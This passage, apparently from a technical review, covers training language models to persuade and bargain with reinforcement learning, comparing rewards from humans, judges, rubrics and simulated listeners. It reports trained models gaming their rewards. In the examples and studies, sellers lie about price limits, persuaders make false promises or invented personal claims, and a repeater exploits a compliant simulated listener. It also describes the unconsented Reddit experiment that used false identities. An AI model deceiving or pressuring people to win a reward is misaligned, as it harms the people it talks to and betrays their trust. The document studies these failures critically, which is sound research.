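In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker can determine in a single run whether a proof is valid. Comparing two mathematical policies is still a statistical problem. Each attempt is either right or wrong, so detecting a difference of 2.32 points in accuracy could take up to 7,290 attempts per policy, more than ten times the number of conversations. But at DeepSeek's cost of about 4 cents per attempt, the attempts for both policies would total less than $600. Researchers can also reduce the noise by giving both policies the same problems.

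The 1,340 conversations needed for the persuaders would cost about £2,400 in participants' time, assuming nine minutes each and the £12 an hour that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid their listeners. That is affordable for a single test of two finished policies, but DeepSeek's main training run used 5.3 million graded attempts, and the same number of conversations would cost about £9.5 million. Each conversation would also provide a much noisier reward than DeepSeek's attempts did.

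### Whether the ratings can be trusted

More participants reduce noise, but they do not correct for *demand effects*, in which people give the answer they think the researchers want. These are an obvious concern here because someone who has just talked with a persuader can easily guess which way the rating is supposed to move. When researchers compare two policies, the demand effect cancels out if it is the same for both, but not if one policy's purpose is plainer than the other's.

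Evidence from ordinary surveys is reassuring about whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five earlier designs with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling people what the researchers expected did not change the results. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. If doubts remain, researchers can openly ask some participants to give higher answers and others to give lower ones, then measure how far the answers move.

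The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays another possible explanation for the first result, that people in online experiments do not react to such hints because they are not paying attention. If so, their answers would contain little bias of this kind but a lot of noise. People who have just exchanged six messages with a persuader are probably more attentive than people clicking through a survey, so the reassuring result may not apply to them.

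Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. This is good evidence that the 1.9 points that remained reflect real persuasion. It is weaker evidence for the 11 points that disappeared, because people could have forgotten the arguments, heard opposing ones, or initially reported agreement out of politeness.

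The first rating makes the comparison much more precise, but it could also alert people to what the study is about or make them want to appear consistent. An influential paper recommended asking before and after whenever possible, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that that paper's conclusion rests on just six experiments, all with convenience samples.

Some researchers object to measuring persuasion as a shift in a rating. *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset of repeated conversations, criticises treating attitude change as a single end point after one exposure. Wardle and colleagues go further, arguing that persuasion is a process that also includes behaviour, lasting changes in belief and how people look for information afterwards. They still accept that randomised experiments are essential for finding out what causes a change.

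Wardle and colleagues draw mainly on transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one said it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". The researchers suggest that others may defer to a chatbot because they imagine it has access to all available knowledge. A rating does not show whether someone changed their view for that reason or because they weighed the evidence.

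## Building a reward when no answer can be checked

Paying people to join millions of practice conversations would cost too much, so designers look for a cheaper reward to substitute for the listener's decision. They can train a model to predict what people would do, have a language model judge the conversation, score it against written criteria, check parts of it with a program, or measure a simulated listener's stated beliefs after the conversation.

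### Reward models trained on people

A reward model is usually a language model with a small addition. In the standard design that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, an extra layer turns the model's internal state into a single number, the score. For ordinary assistants, the training data are comparisons: annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. If $y_w$ is the response they picked and $y_l$ the other, training minimises

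$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for such data. If the model gives the preferred response a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the first, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31.

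Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to all of them would change nothing. For this reason, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shifted the scores so that human-written examples averaged zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the raw score is not an absolute measurement. For example, a charity appeal with a score of 3 might persuade everyone or no one.

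Persuasion studies allow a more direct target, because participants rate their view before and after. A reward model can learn to predict the change $\Delta$ itself, for example by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y) - \Delta\big)^2$$

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 human conversations to predict belief change, so a score of 5 means an expected rise of 5 points. At nine minutes each and £12 an hour, that many conversations would cost about £100,000 in participants' time. Once trained, the model can score any number of new messages for the cost of the computing.

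GRPO subtracts the group average, so a score without a fixed zero is good enough for training. The more important difference is that comparisons record which message an annotator thinks is more persuasive, whereas the change in a rating comes from the person being persuaded. Annotators often disagree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on the more persuasive of two arguments 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs of legal arguments, also 56%.

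Changes in ratings are noisy too, but squared error is smallest when a model predicts the average change, so with enough data much of the noise cancels out. A model trained to minimize this error can also rank messages. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error of individual scores also reduces an upper limit on the error in comparing pairs.

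Both kinds of model learn what correlates with success, which may not be what causes it. A reward model trained on the donation experiment of Wang and colleagues would give high scores to messages explaining how to donate, even if these mostly went to people who had already decided to give. A policy trained on its scores would then send those messages to everybody. Designers can reduce this problem by choosing at random among several candidate messages while they collect the data.

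### Language models as judges

Using a language model as a judge requires no human data. The designer gives the model the transcript and a description of success, asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and rescales it to between 0 and 1. This takes an afternoon to set up, and changing the goal only requires editing the prompt. A judge uses more compute than a program that compares two answers, because every rating requires running another large model in the training loop. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) objects to judges partly for this reason.

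Judges are also poor at recognising what changes people's minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight language models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The models played the part of the poster, read the replies one at a time, and decided whether each had changed their view. GPT-5.5 did best, but all eight models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, barely better than guessing.

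The test is hard. Posters may have skipped some of the unmarked replies, and Chen and colleagues did not report how well other people would do at the same task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* a model judge did much better, matching the majority of human annotators 72% of the time. But those annotators were comparing arguments, while the Reddit posters were reporting a change in their own view. Differences in the models and texts could also explain the gap.

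The models' errors as judges had a pattern, which is a bigger problem than random errors, since those would mostly slow training down. People were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post, but the models more often judged replies persuasive when they stayed close to it. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A policy trained on their verdicts would learn to repeat the listener's terms when something new would have worked better. Combining several judges would not help much, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

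### Rubrics and rule checks

A judge has an easier job if each question is small. Instead of asking how good a medical answer is, a designer can ask whether it names the likely cause, mentions the main risk and says when to see a doctor. Such a list of criteria is a *rubric*. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

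where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is the ordinary verifiable reward.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, based on reference answers. They then trained a small model with GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In a separate comparison they trained on 3,500 health prompts and tested on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations:

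| Reward used in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

In the last three rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better than the weighted sum. A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. But HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, so it favours models trained on them. The relative improvement of rubric training over plain ratings was up to 31% on HealthBench and at most 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

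Rubrics have since spread to other open-ended tasks. *ARES* (2026) generates questions and rubrics automatically from documents. A model trained with these scored 6.41 points higher on HealthBench and 15.49 points higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions, than one trained to predict the text of the same documents. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either alone.

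Fixed rubrics become less useful during training. Once all eight attempts in a group meet a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and no longer affects the advantages. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore revises the criteria as the model improves.

Some of these methods have been applied to conversation. *When and What to Ask* (2026) trains a model to ask for missing information before it answers. A judge marks which of the missing details each question covers, then compares the final answer with a hidden correct one. For emotional support, where no correct answer exists, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a new rubric at every turn, because the person's needs may have changed. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) applies rubrics to spoken dialogue, with a reward model that compares each reply with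 a reference reply in the same context.

So rubrics can guide a model through many turns. Apart from the check against the hidden answer, these rewards measure the quality of the replies, but a good reply can still fail to persuade. A judge with access to the charity's accounts can check whether the persuader answered a question about spending accurately, but it cannot reliably assess whether the participant now thinks better of the charity. The large collection of rubrics behind *RISE-RL* (2026) covers writing, health, chat, science and instruction following, but has no category for persuasion.

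Some criteria do not need a judge at all. *ImpRIF* (2026) combines the two kinds in multi-turn dialogue. With $n$ constraints that code can check and $m$ that a judge must score, its reward is

$$R = \frac{n R_{\text{code}} + m R_{\text{judge}}}{n+m}$$

so every criterion counts equally. *UserLM-R1* (2026) also adds rule-based rewards to rubric scores, in training models to play users. In the charity example, a program could check that the opening message discloses that the persuader is an AI, and that any figure it quotes appears in the charity's accounts. Such checks cost almost nothing and give the same result every time. They are useful as limits on the policy, since a persuader can pass all of them without persuading anyone.

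### Cheng and You: asking a simulated listener

A simulated listener replies to whatever the policy writes and can state its opinion at the end. A practice conversation then requires only computing time, and the reward nominally measures belief. Cheng and You (2025) trained a persuader this way in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, starting from an economic theory called *Bayesian persuasion*.

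The theory concerns a sender who controls what a receiver can find out. Both start with the same belief $\mu_0$ about an unknown fact. The sender commits in advance to a rule for which signal to send in each case. The receiver knows the rule, sees the signal, updates the belief by the laws of probability, and then chooses the action that is best for the receiver.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that a charity is effective, and will give only if that chance is at least 50%. The charity must publish the result of an evaluation but can choose how strict it is. If the evaluation is perfectly accurate, the donor gives 30% of the time. The charity could instead choose an evaluation that passes every effective charity and three in seven ineffective ones. The charity then passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and if it passes, the chance that it is effective is 0.3/0.6 = 50%.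 The donor now gives 60% of the time, despite knowing how lenient the evaluation is. On average the donor is no better off than if they never gave.

In general, the sender looks for the spread of resulting beliefs $\mu$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{v}(\mu)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\mu] = \mu_0$$

where $\hat{v}(\mu)$ is the sender's payoff when the receiver holds belief $\mu$. The condition means that beliefs have to average out to the starting one. In the example, 60% of the time the belief is 0.5 and 40% of the time it is 0, for an average of 0.3.

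Cheng and You replaced the sender and the receiver with language models and took claims to argue about from four collections of human arguments, one of them from ChangeMyView. The listener, Llama-3.1-8B, chose one of seven positions, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7). The reward was

$$r = v(a) - \hat{v}(\mu_0)$$

where $v(a)$ is the score of the position it chose after the persuader's message and $\hat{v}(\mu_0)$ is the score expected from its starting belief. Moving the listener from 4 to 5 earned a reward of 1.

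They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 2,700 examples. One version used GRPO and another used PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. Testing used 475 examples, with either one message or three rounds of conversation. These are the average gains after three rounds, in points on the seven-point scale:

| Listener | Before training | PPO | GRPO |
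|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Training nearly doubled the gain against the familiar listener, but the increase of 0.17 points is less than 3% of the scale's range. With a single message, the gain rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. The trained model came close to the much larger, untrained Llama-3.3-70B, which gained 0.44, but remained far behind DeepSeek-R1, which gained 1.27.

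The model's gains also rose with both listeners it had not practised on, though only slightly with Qwen, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. The choice of listener mattered more than the training. Before any training, the same persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as Llama. A high reward may therefore mean only that the listener is easy to sway.

Some results fit the theory, which predicts that persuasion works best on undecided people. The gains were generally larger when the listener started with medium to high confidence in the claim. But the set-up departs from the theory in other ways. The persuader writes a message without committing to a rule in advance, and many debate topics have no underlying fact that anyone could look up. Cheng and You say their framework focuses on truthful persuasion, but the reward depends only on the listener's final position,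 so a false argument gets the same reward as an equally persuasive true one.

To check that the simulated listener behaved plausibly, they asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade it. The reviewers' ratings indicated that its opinion moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This makes the simulation more credible but does not show that the same messages would persuade the reviewers. Chen and colleagues' results make it less credible, because their models also played listeners and hardly matched the real ones. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* argues that simulated listeners tend to be unrealistically compliant or stubborn, and computes a reward for each turn from the listener model's internal probabilities instead of its stated opinion.

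### Three rewards for the same conversations

These rewards can give their highest scores to different conversations. Suppose the charity persuader has three conversations. In A, the informed refusal from earlier, the participant gets an accurate answer about the charity's spending but needs the bonus for rent. In B, the model describes the charity correctly but also promises to donate, which it cannot do, and the participant gives 60%. In C, the model responds warmly to the participant's doubts without giving much information, and the participant sounds enthusiastic but gives 10%.

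One reward is the donation. Another is a rubric with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used: describing the charity's work accurately (1.0), avoiding false statements (0.9), responding to concerns (0.7) and explaining how to donate (0.3). Conversation A meets all but the last criterion, so its reward is 2.6/2.9 = 0.90. B meets the first and last, and C all but the first. The third reward comes from a simulated listener that reads each transcript as if it were the participant and reports how far its support for the charity moved on a seven-point scale. The changes here are invented for the example. The GRPO advantages are in brackets:

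| Reward | A: informed refusal | B: false promise | C: warm reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | 0 (−0.89) | 0.6 (+1.40) | 0.1 (−0.51) |
| Rubric | 0.90 (+1.25) | 0.45 (−1.19) | 0.66 (−0.06) |
| Simulated listener | +1 (0) | 0 (−1.22) | +2 (+1.22) |

Each reward makes a different conversation more likely. Training on donations teaches the model to make the false promise, and training on the rubric discourages it almost as strongly. If any false statement cancelled the reward for the donation, conversation C, which raised 10% of one bonus, would have the highest reward in the first row.

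### Bargaining, where the result is a number

Buyers and sellers also try to change each other's decisions, and their success has a price. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller to negotiate with three buyers at once, each in a separate conversation. The buyers were language models with hidden budgets. The seller could send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer, so it had to decide whom to pursue. Its reward was

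$$R = \begin{cases} \min\left\{1,\ \dfrac{P - C}{L - C}\right\} & \text{if it sells at price } P \ge C \\ 0 & \text{if there is no deal} \\ -1 & \text{if it breaks a rule} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the seller's cost and $L$ is the list price. Offering to sell below cost counts as breaking a rule. Every message contains the offer in a fixed format, so a short program can calculate the reward without a judge.

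Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 72 updates on 802 products from Amazon. It learned in stages. By the twelfth update it had almost stopped selling below cost, which it had done in about a quarter of negotiations. It then closed more deals, but at prices barely above cost. From about the thirtieth update it began to test all three buyers and hold out for the one with the most money. These are the results on 128 new products:

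| Seller | Average reward | Negotiations ending in a deal | Deals with the highest-budget buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.151 | 35.5% | 57.1% |
| After training | 0.580 | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 68.0% | 38.2% |

Some of this lead came from training under the test conditions, in which one buyer could always afford the list price and opening offers revealed little about budgets. With five more varied buyers who chose their own opening offers, the trained seller earned 0.540 and GPT-5.1 earned 0.400.

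The method also works for buyers. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a buyer whose reward was the share it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. The trained model earned 0.766 and GPT-5.4 earned 0.402. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, which the trained buyer had never faced, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408, still more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same opponent. *Learning to Sell* (2026) extends the approach to several products at once, and its 30-billion-parameter seller matched or beat models with more than a trillion parameters.

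Bargaining only partly avoids the difficulties of persuasion. A real seller knows the price, the cost and the list price, and so could calculate the same reward after a real sale. The buyer's reward depends on the seller's cost, which the buyer's side knows only in a simulation. A checkable price can be used to measure the result, but the model still needs another party to practise with, and in all the training runs that party was a language model.

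### What a price leaves out

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a seller offers a stroller accessory with a cost of $18.75 and a list price of $34.99. Before training, the seller accepted $19.00 from the first buyer it approached, for a reward of 0.015. After training, it told one buyer "I cannot go below $34.99", then sold to another for $32.50, for a reward of 0.847. The reward did not penalize the seller for making a false claim.

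Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured this side effect in *Used Car Salesbots?*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to bargain over groceries and household goods, rewarding it for its share of the possible gain. GPT-5.2 rated how honest the model was about its own price limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even against its own interest. Training as a buyer lowered this rating by 0.35 points, and training as a seller lowered it by up to 0.72. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so buyers who agreed lost money on average.

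When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, it reached fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. A judge rated honesty, which was easier than most judging tasks because the judge could compare each statement with the true limits. The buyers' losses were calculated by simple arithmetic, without a judge. *EvoEmo* (2025) found psychological pressure and mild deception in sellers optimised by a different method, and attributes both to a payoff that includes the final price but no penalty for how the seller achieved it.

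People also care about more than the terms of a deal. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) uses a standard questionnaire that covers the terms, how people feel about their own performance, whether the process was fair, and the relationship with the other party. Of these, price measures only part of the terms. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) suggests optimising a weighted combination of the negotiator's own gain, the joint gain and the other party's satisfaction.

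Only the other party can report how satisfied they are with a negotiation, whereas a price can be read from the deal. In a large negotiation competition between AI agents, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found a correlation of 0.54 between how satisfied AI counterparts were with an agent and how satisfied human counterparts were with it. Simulated counterparts can therefore supply part of this measure, but they would miss much of what makes people more satisfied with one negotiator than another.

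## Choosing whom the model practises on

Whatever the reward, the model needs someone to talk to while it learns to persuade. Designers can recruit people, reuse existing conversations, or have a language model play the listener. Unlike a mathematics problem, none of these options gives the model both unlimited attempts and a correct verdict on each one.

### Practice with people

Human listeners are realistic because they are the audience the model will eventually have to persuade. However, they are expensive: we estimated earlier that a run the size of DeepSeek's would cost £9.5 million. They also remember what they have read, so designers cannot return them to the same point in a conversation to give GRPO several attempts.

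The alternative is to try each reply on a different person, but people differ a lot. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, two policies differed by 2.32 points, while people's ratings had a standard deviation of 15.2 points after adjustment. If four people talk to each policy, the better one gets the higher average only about 59% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 230 people per policy.

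Even this works only from the start of a conversation, because by the fourth turn eight participants will each have said something different. Designers could ask a new participant to read the first three turns of someone else's conversation and continue it, but the new participant may not share the doubts the other person expressed.

Participants would also receive many clumsy, false or pushy messages early in training, because reinforcement learning works by trial and error. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) lists as one advantage of simulation that it avoids the risks of exposing people to undertrained models.

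### The limit set by consent

Paid participants know they are being studied, which may change how they respond. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this by not telling the people they studied. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, a judge model chose one through a knockout tournament, and the account posted it. The poster never saw the other 15, so nobody knows whether the judge chose the most persuasive one.

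After the researchers discarded posts that had since been deleted, 478 remained. Posters credited 17% of the ordinary AI replies with changing their view. The rate was 18% when the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts. It was 9% for a model fine-tuned on replies that had changed minds. Human replies had a rate of 3%, but the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies, so part of the difference could come from which posts the accounts answered.

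The accounts also used false identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. According to the abstract, a researcher had reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that critics objected to the lack of informed consent, and that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were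 not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

The study tested its models but did not train them on the outcomes. Training them that way would mean deceiving far more people, since four months of posting produced fewer usable outcomes than the 512 attempts in each of DeepSeek's 10,400 training steps.

Researchers can obtain consent without revealing everything at the start. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) told participants only afterwards that their partner had been a language model. But the participants had agreed to join an experiment, knew that the topics might be contentious and could stop at any time.

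### Learning from past conversations

Old transcripts are easy to reuse. Wang and colleagues released 1,017 donation conversations, and companies that run chatbots hold far more, some of which end with the user saying they have changed their mind. Learning a policy only from a fixed collection of transcripts is called *offline* reinforcement learning.

A transcript shows the result of only one reply at each point. If the persuader answered a worry about waste with a sad story and got no donation, the transcript does not show whether figures from the charity's accounts would have worked better. Offline learning fills some of these gaps by combining conversations. Suppose a good opening question brings out the participant's worry about waste, but the persuader then makes them feel guilty and gets no donation. In another conversation, a clumsy opening leads to the same worry, and the persuader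 answers it with figures and gets a donation. The recursive equation for $Q$ gives the worried state a high value because the second conversation ended in a donation, and passes that value back to the good opening in the first. The policy can then learn to combine the good opening with the good answer, although no persuader in the data did both.

The same equation can also overestimate the value of a reply. It takes the highest value among the possible next messages, including messages that appear in no transcript, whose values are guesses. If 20 untested replies are each worth 0.3 and the guesses have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest guess will average about 0.49. A model that could talk to people would correct that guess by sending the reply and seeing the result, but a model trained offline cannot. Offline methods therefore lower their estimates for messages that the data do not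 support, an adjustment called *pessimism*.

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, used a method of this kind on the donation conversations. Its final policy is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{\alpha(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is a model trained to imitate the conversations, $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the state, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the policy favours high values. Suppose the imitator tells a story 80% of the time and cites figures 20% of the time, and citing figures is worth 0.5 more. With $\alpha = 2$, the weight on figures grows by a factor of $e^{2 \times 0.5} = 2.72$ relative to the story, and their probability rises from 20% to 40%. (Hong and colleagues apply the formula to each token, but the principle is the same.) A reply that the imitator would never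 write stays at zero, however valuable it might be.

So the data must contain some good persuasion, and many human persuaders are not very good. The idea behind *hindsight regeneration* is that a better reply is easier to think of once you know how the listener reacted. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads a finished conversation and proposes alternatives to the persuader's messages. It can see, for example, that a story failed because the listener distrusted charities.
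2. A model fine-tuned on the human conversations continues from the new message to the end, writing both sides. Untuned models made the listener too agreeable. The fine-tuned model still tended to write an average listener, so Hong and colleagues trained another version on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards and used it some of the time.
3. A language model estimates the donation at the end of the new conversation, guided by a few real conversations and their donations.
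4. Offline reinforcement learning trains the persuader on the old and new conversations together, five times as many as in the original set.

Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. They compared it with several alternatives in conversations with 15 people, and then with simulated users played by GPT-3.5, with 400 conversations per method. These are the average donations in dollars, out of a possible $2:

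| Method | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted to choose a strategy at each turn | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, searching over possible continuations | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Imitation of the best human conversations | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of the best conversations after regeneration | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Offline learning from conversations invented from scratch | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Offline learning with hindsight regeneration | 0.57 | 0.85 |

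In simulation, the method clearly outperformed the others. Imitating the best of the regenerated conversations did much worse than applying reinforcement learning to them, so better examples alone were not enough. With people, the method led the next best by five cents, but donations varied so much (a standard deviation of 75 cents) that this difference could easily be chance.

Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to the large share of simulated users who are unfriendly or sceptical, because their persuader handles such users best. But language models also wrote most of the persuader's training conversations, so it may partly have learned what works on language models. When a message is changed and the conversation is regenerated from that point, the new part is also simulated.

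In one published example, meant to show adaptation to a parent, the persuader claims to have children of its own. This claim resembles the promises to donate that a model can copy from human persuaders.

### How simulated listeners differ from people

Designers can restart a conversation from a saved point when a language model plays the listener. For example, they can save the conversation after the listener's third reply, generate eight different next messages and play each version to the end. The listener has the same instructions and history every time, so the differences in reward come from the persuader's messages and from chance, as GRPO requires.

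But the simulated listener also decides which messages earn a reward. If it reacts differently from a person, training will favour the wrong ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared human and simulated customers directly. They had 451 people and 31 language models play airline and shop customers in the same 165 tasks, all served by the same AI agent. People kept 29.0% of their turns short and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers tended to provide every detail at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they often suggested another approach where a person would have complained. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

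On an overall index from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Practising with an overly agreeable partner probably harms a persuader's training more than a customer service agent's, since customers want the agent to succeed.

Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison for persuasion by testing eight models on ChangeMyView replies. The models agreed with the original posters only slightly more than they would by guessing, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.079 to 0.178 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

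The eight models also erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had persuaded people, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that had not. Using either one as the listener therefore means training against a partner that is too hard or too easy to persuade. All eight were harder to persuade when the prompt asked them to judge as an outside observer instead of playing the person who wrote the post.

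In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), about 1,200 American adults read a fixed statement or talked with a chatbot that promoted environmentally friendly behaviour. Language models then went through the same procedure, some simulating the participants and others simulating invented people. The simulated participants ended 7.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than real people who started with the same level of belief in climate change, and the invented people ended 11.1 points higher.

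A simulated listener that only exaggerates human reactions would do little harm in training. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so a listener that always changed its view three times as much as a person does would produce exactly the same advantages. The harm comes when the listener is persuaded by different messages than a person would be.

There are signs of this in the same study. Across its four persuasion strategies, results for simulated and real people had a correlation of −0.89 for climate belief and −0.91 for support for climate policy. With only four strategies, either correlation could be due to chance, but neither is a reason to trust how the simulation ranked the strategies.

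Doudkin and colleagues had used such a ranking to design their study. They ran 15,000 simulated interactions to narrow seven strategies down to four, and plain scientific information was one of the three they dropped. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that giving people facts was among the best ways to change attitudes, so the simulation may have eliminated a strategy that works.

### Giving the listener beliefs

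Some researchers try to make the simulated listener's changes of mind follow explicit rules. Moore and colleagues began by recording how people's beliefs change during a conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a claim before talking with GPT-5 and again after each of its messages. About half barely changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reversed the change, which a single rating at the end would not have shown.

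Their simulated listener stores its beliefs as probabilities in a small network. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, one supporting belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into points and estimates which beliefs each point is relevant to. A formula then raises or lowers those beliefs, depending partly on whether the listener responds to logic, emotion or authority. Finally, the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

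A language model rated how human the conversations looked, from 0 to 100. Conversations with this listener scored 81.3, those with real people 80.0 and those with an ordinary prompted model 64.7. This is weak evidence, because language models are poor at recognising what persuades people. In a test that used people's own reported beliefs, this listener predicted their final beliefs only slightly better than the ordinary model did, with an average error of 0.143 against 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1.

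Another test used a persuader that only repeated, in every turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. This persuader changed the ordinary simulated listener's belief more than GPT-5 did. In one case, about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the listener's belief at 0.03, while the repeated sentence raised it to 0.92. Moore and colleagues also ranked the repeater against five leading language models. It came second with the ordinary listener and last with the listener that stored its beliefs.

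They did not test the repeater on people, but it seems very unlikely to beat GPT-5. A policy trained against the ordinary listener could earn a high reward by learning to repeat itself.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, take their rules from psychology and economics. One of them, Grether's model, changes the standard formula for updating a belief:

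$$\text{new odds} = (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta} \times (\text{old odds})^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Someone with $\beta$ below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and someone with $\alpha$ below 1 gives too little weight to what they believed before. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 30% chance that a charity is effective, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the charity is effective as if it is not. A Bayesian donor's belief rises to 63%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises only to 46%, so a donor who requires at least 50% would donate in the first case but not in the second.

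Large models could roughly follow such rules when a prompt described them, but small models could not, so Cheng and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO, using evidence from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the model's stated belief and the belief the formula gave. Training reduced the error by 26.5% on average on rules with parameters outside the training range.

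The listener thus had a verifiable reward, but it measured only whether the listener followed the formula, not whether real people do. There is some evidence that the formula helps. When Cheng and colleagues fitted its parameters to court records, stronger models matched the historical verdicts more often than they did with prompts describing a judge's character.

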